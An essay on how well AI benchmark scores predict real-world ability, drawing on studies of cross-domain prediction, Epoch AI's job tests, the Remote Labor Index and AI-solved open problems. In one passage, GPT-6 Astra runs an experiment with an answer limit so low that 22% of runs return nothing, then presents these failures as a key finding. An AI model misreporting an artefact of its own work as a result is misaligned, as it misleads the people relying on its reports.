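*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested how well evidence from one field predicts ability in another, using benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It counted a test item as saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all solved it. The researchers then used transcripts of newer models correctly solving saturated items to predict how those models would do on the harder items.

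In the best method, a language model read two transcripts for the same item and judged which came from the more capable model. The method then used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgements into a capability estimate. The table shows average squared error, so lower is better. The baseline predicts that every new model will match the average of the earlier ones.

| Source of the transcripts | Error in predicting coding | Error in predicting cybersecurity |
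|---|---|---|
| The same field | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| The other of these two fields | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Baseline, no transcripts | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts also predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. But science transcripts predicted coding ability with 11 times the error of coding transcripts. Mathematics transcripts had 18 times the error, which was worse than the baseline.

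The multiples are large partly because their divisor, the error from the coding transcripts, is only 0.14. The comparison with the baseline is more informative, and neither mathematics nor science beat it significantly. A brilliant solution to a mathematics problem is therefore poor evidence for forecasting how well a model can repair software.

This result is about prediction, not transfer of learning, because nobody trained a model in one field and tested it in another. The cause is also unclear. The coding and cybersecurity tasks were for agents, while the mathematics and science tasks involved no tools, so the difference could come from the format, the subject or both. Testing models on mathematics problems that require an agent to use tools, and on coding questions that don't, would help separate the two.

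The method also failed when developers changed how they trained models. In early 2025, the first widely available reasoning models wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. Judges from the previous half-year underestimated all five reasoning models in the mathematics test. Their average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. Removing the written reasoning reduced the error by only about half.

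One of the study's examples suggests how such a method can fail. Two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the one that derived its answer step by step, missing a mistake in the derivation. A preference for written derivations will predict ability as long as better models write more of them, but a new training method can end that relationship without warning.

### From benchmarks to jobs

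Epoch AI has tried to measure how well benchmark performance carries over to jobs by testing AI on its own staff's work. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher proposed picking real tasks, checking how well AI does them and repeating the exercise as models improve. The AI failed every task in that first attempt. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported on a larger set of tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the models on the criteria they would expect a human employee's work to meet.

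The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of these points. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that supplies the experimental set-up tests whether a model can run an experiment, but not whether it can notice that the result is an artefact.

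In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a gap that nobody could have predicted from the index. None of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

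The gap must come from chance or from something other than the ability the index measures. The October study had 11 tasks, so a 17-point difference in the average is a total of 187 points, which a few very uneven tasks could produce. The tasks also come from a single employer, whose staff write about AI for a living.

A company whose agent averages 82% may be able to automate much less than 82% of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the agent meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so about 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how steady progress on parts of a job can have little effect for years and then a large one. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could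 usually do it acceptably on the first try.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

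| Date of result | Best agent's automation rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported the lowest figure. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest figure, for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra tied for first on Epoch's index in October, so for them equal index scores did go with about equal success at paid work.

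A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence against the view that AI progress is confined to benchmarks. But not all of the improvement came from the models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the set-up behind the mid-2026 results. Each agent had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent criticised its work like a demanding client before it made revisions. With that set-up, Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, so the added software alone can't explain the difference.

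Freelance projects are also nearer to benchmarks than most jobs are, because the client has already decided what to ask for, written a brief and gathered the files. An employee often has to find out what the problem is, and may need to know why last year's solution failed. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the index covers a wide range of knowledge domains but little of the social context of a job.

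### Two students and a biologist

The argument that these gains hide weak generalisation became prominent in late 2025. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the field. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and thought that AI models are more like the first.

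The comparison works because the two students' scores have different causes. In the one-factor model, 10,000 hours of practice can produce a high score through the test-specific term, so that score is weak evidence of general ability. After only 100 hours, general ability is the more likely explanation. Someone who knew only the scores would make the same forecast for both students. The heavily trained student may still have general ability. Unlike any human student, a model may also have had the equivalent of 10,000 hours in law, medicine and accounting.

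Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers' behaviour shows how poorly models generalise. Developers pay other companies to build training environments for using web browsers or making financial models in Excel, while people don't have to practise with every program they might use. Patel reasons that this expensive preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do.

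Patel's main example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a working day contains many such small judgements. Building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. People are valuable because they can learn to make each judgement from a little feedback.

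The argument about developers' behaviour is weaker than the one about the biologist. A developer may train a model on Excel even if the model could learn it on the job, because one round of training serves millions of users. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Evidence since then is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded from results on a complex board game that AI struggles to learn from experience. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who sees this as a major advance in exploring unfamiliar environments and learning efficiently. But these games last minutes or hours, so the result doesn't show whether AI can keep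 learning for months, as a new employee does.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor record, whatever the merits of the argument for weak generalisation. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

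The FrontierMath result is consistent with the views of Sutskever and Patel, who both expect rapid gains on tasks that developers train for. Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for work they find useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2025, Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. At $100 billion, the gap is between two and three orders of magnitude.

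Fast revenue growth doesn't show that AI skills transfer to every job, because the revenue can be concentrated in a few uses, such as coding. A record of forecasts that were too low also doesn't show that forecasters underestimated transfer. They may instead have underestimated how many subjects developers would train on.

### Fast progress with little far transfer

Developers don't need far transfer if they can train on enough kinds of task directly. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, developers build training for $r$ new kinds each month, and each also teaches the model $k$ closely related kinds through near transfer. If these don't overlap, covering everything takes

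$$T = \frac{N}{r(1 + k)}$$

months. With 10,000 kinds of task, 200 new ones a month and four related kinds for each, it takes 10 months. With no transfer at all it takes 50. But if the number built each month doubles every six months, because AI does more of the building, developers finish in about 17 months without any transfer.

When transfer is weak, progress takes more money, computing power and expert labour, but it slows only if one of these runs out. Developers can copy a trained model as often as needed, whereas every new human worker has to learn the skill again. Even very inefficient training is therefore worthwhile for common tasks.

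Patel's biologist example casts doubt on the assumption that $N$ is fixed. If every laboratory and office has its own tasks, and these change from week to week, the list may grow faster than developers can cover it. Who is right then depends on how similar those local tasks are to one another. If a model trained on slides from 1,000 laboratories can read the slides of the next one, near transfer is enough. If it needs new training for each laboratory, Patel is right about the cost.

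A reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that a large group of AI agents could teach themselves a new job by identifying the skills they lack, building training environments and updating the model. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, they could still learn the job sooner. The reply makes an exception for the skill of winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Running a large company through a crisis is similar, since feedback is slow and such crises are rare.

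AI could also speed up AI research, which requires competence in only one field. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. It measured progress with Epoch's index, so it shows faster gains on benchmarks but not how quickly those gains reach other work.

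Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner, a problem people have failed to solve for decades. Models have since solved other problems in mathematics and computer science that had gone unsolved for as long, which weakens this objection.

### Open problems solved by AI

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Known methods took time that grew roughly with the square of the list's length, and many researchers assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. This would save at most about 1% of the time for a million numbers, so the result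 matters because it refutes the assumption.

In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method for connecting a network using links with the smallest total length. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't rely on chance, which solves a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI also helped produce a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

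None of these proofs can have been recalled, because the problems were unsolved. For 3SUM, relying on recognition would have led to the wrong conclusion, since the literature in the training data treated a faster method as unlikely. The proofs are therefore much stronger evidence of flexible reasoning than a high score on published problems.

AI proofs of open problems may still combine known methods. A model trained on nearly all of mathematics could connect a technique from one specialism with a problem in another, where no human expert knew both. That would be real transfer, of the kind that Gick and Holyoak's students found difficult without a hint. Most human proofs also build on existing techniques. A researcher could estimate the transfer distance by tracing each step of a proof to earlier work and checking how often mathematicians had combined those techniques. If the same combination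 was common in neighbouring problems, the transfer was near, even if the problem was famous.

A mathematician or a computer can also check the proofs, an advantage that most work lacks. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker can discard the failed attempts. An agent that negotiates with a supplier usually gets one attempt, and its employer may never learn whether a better deal was possible.
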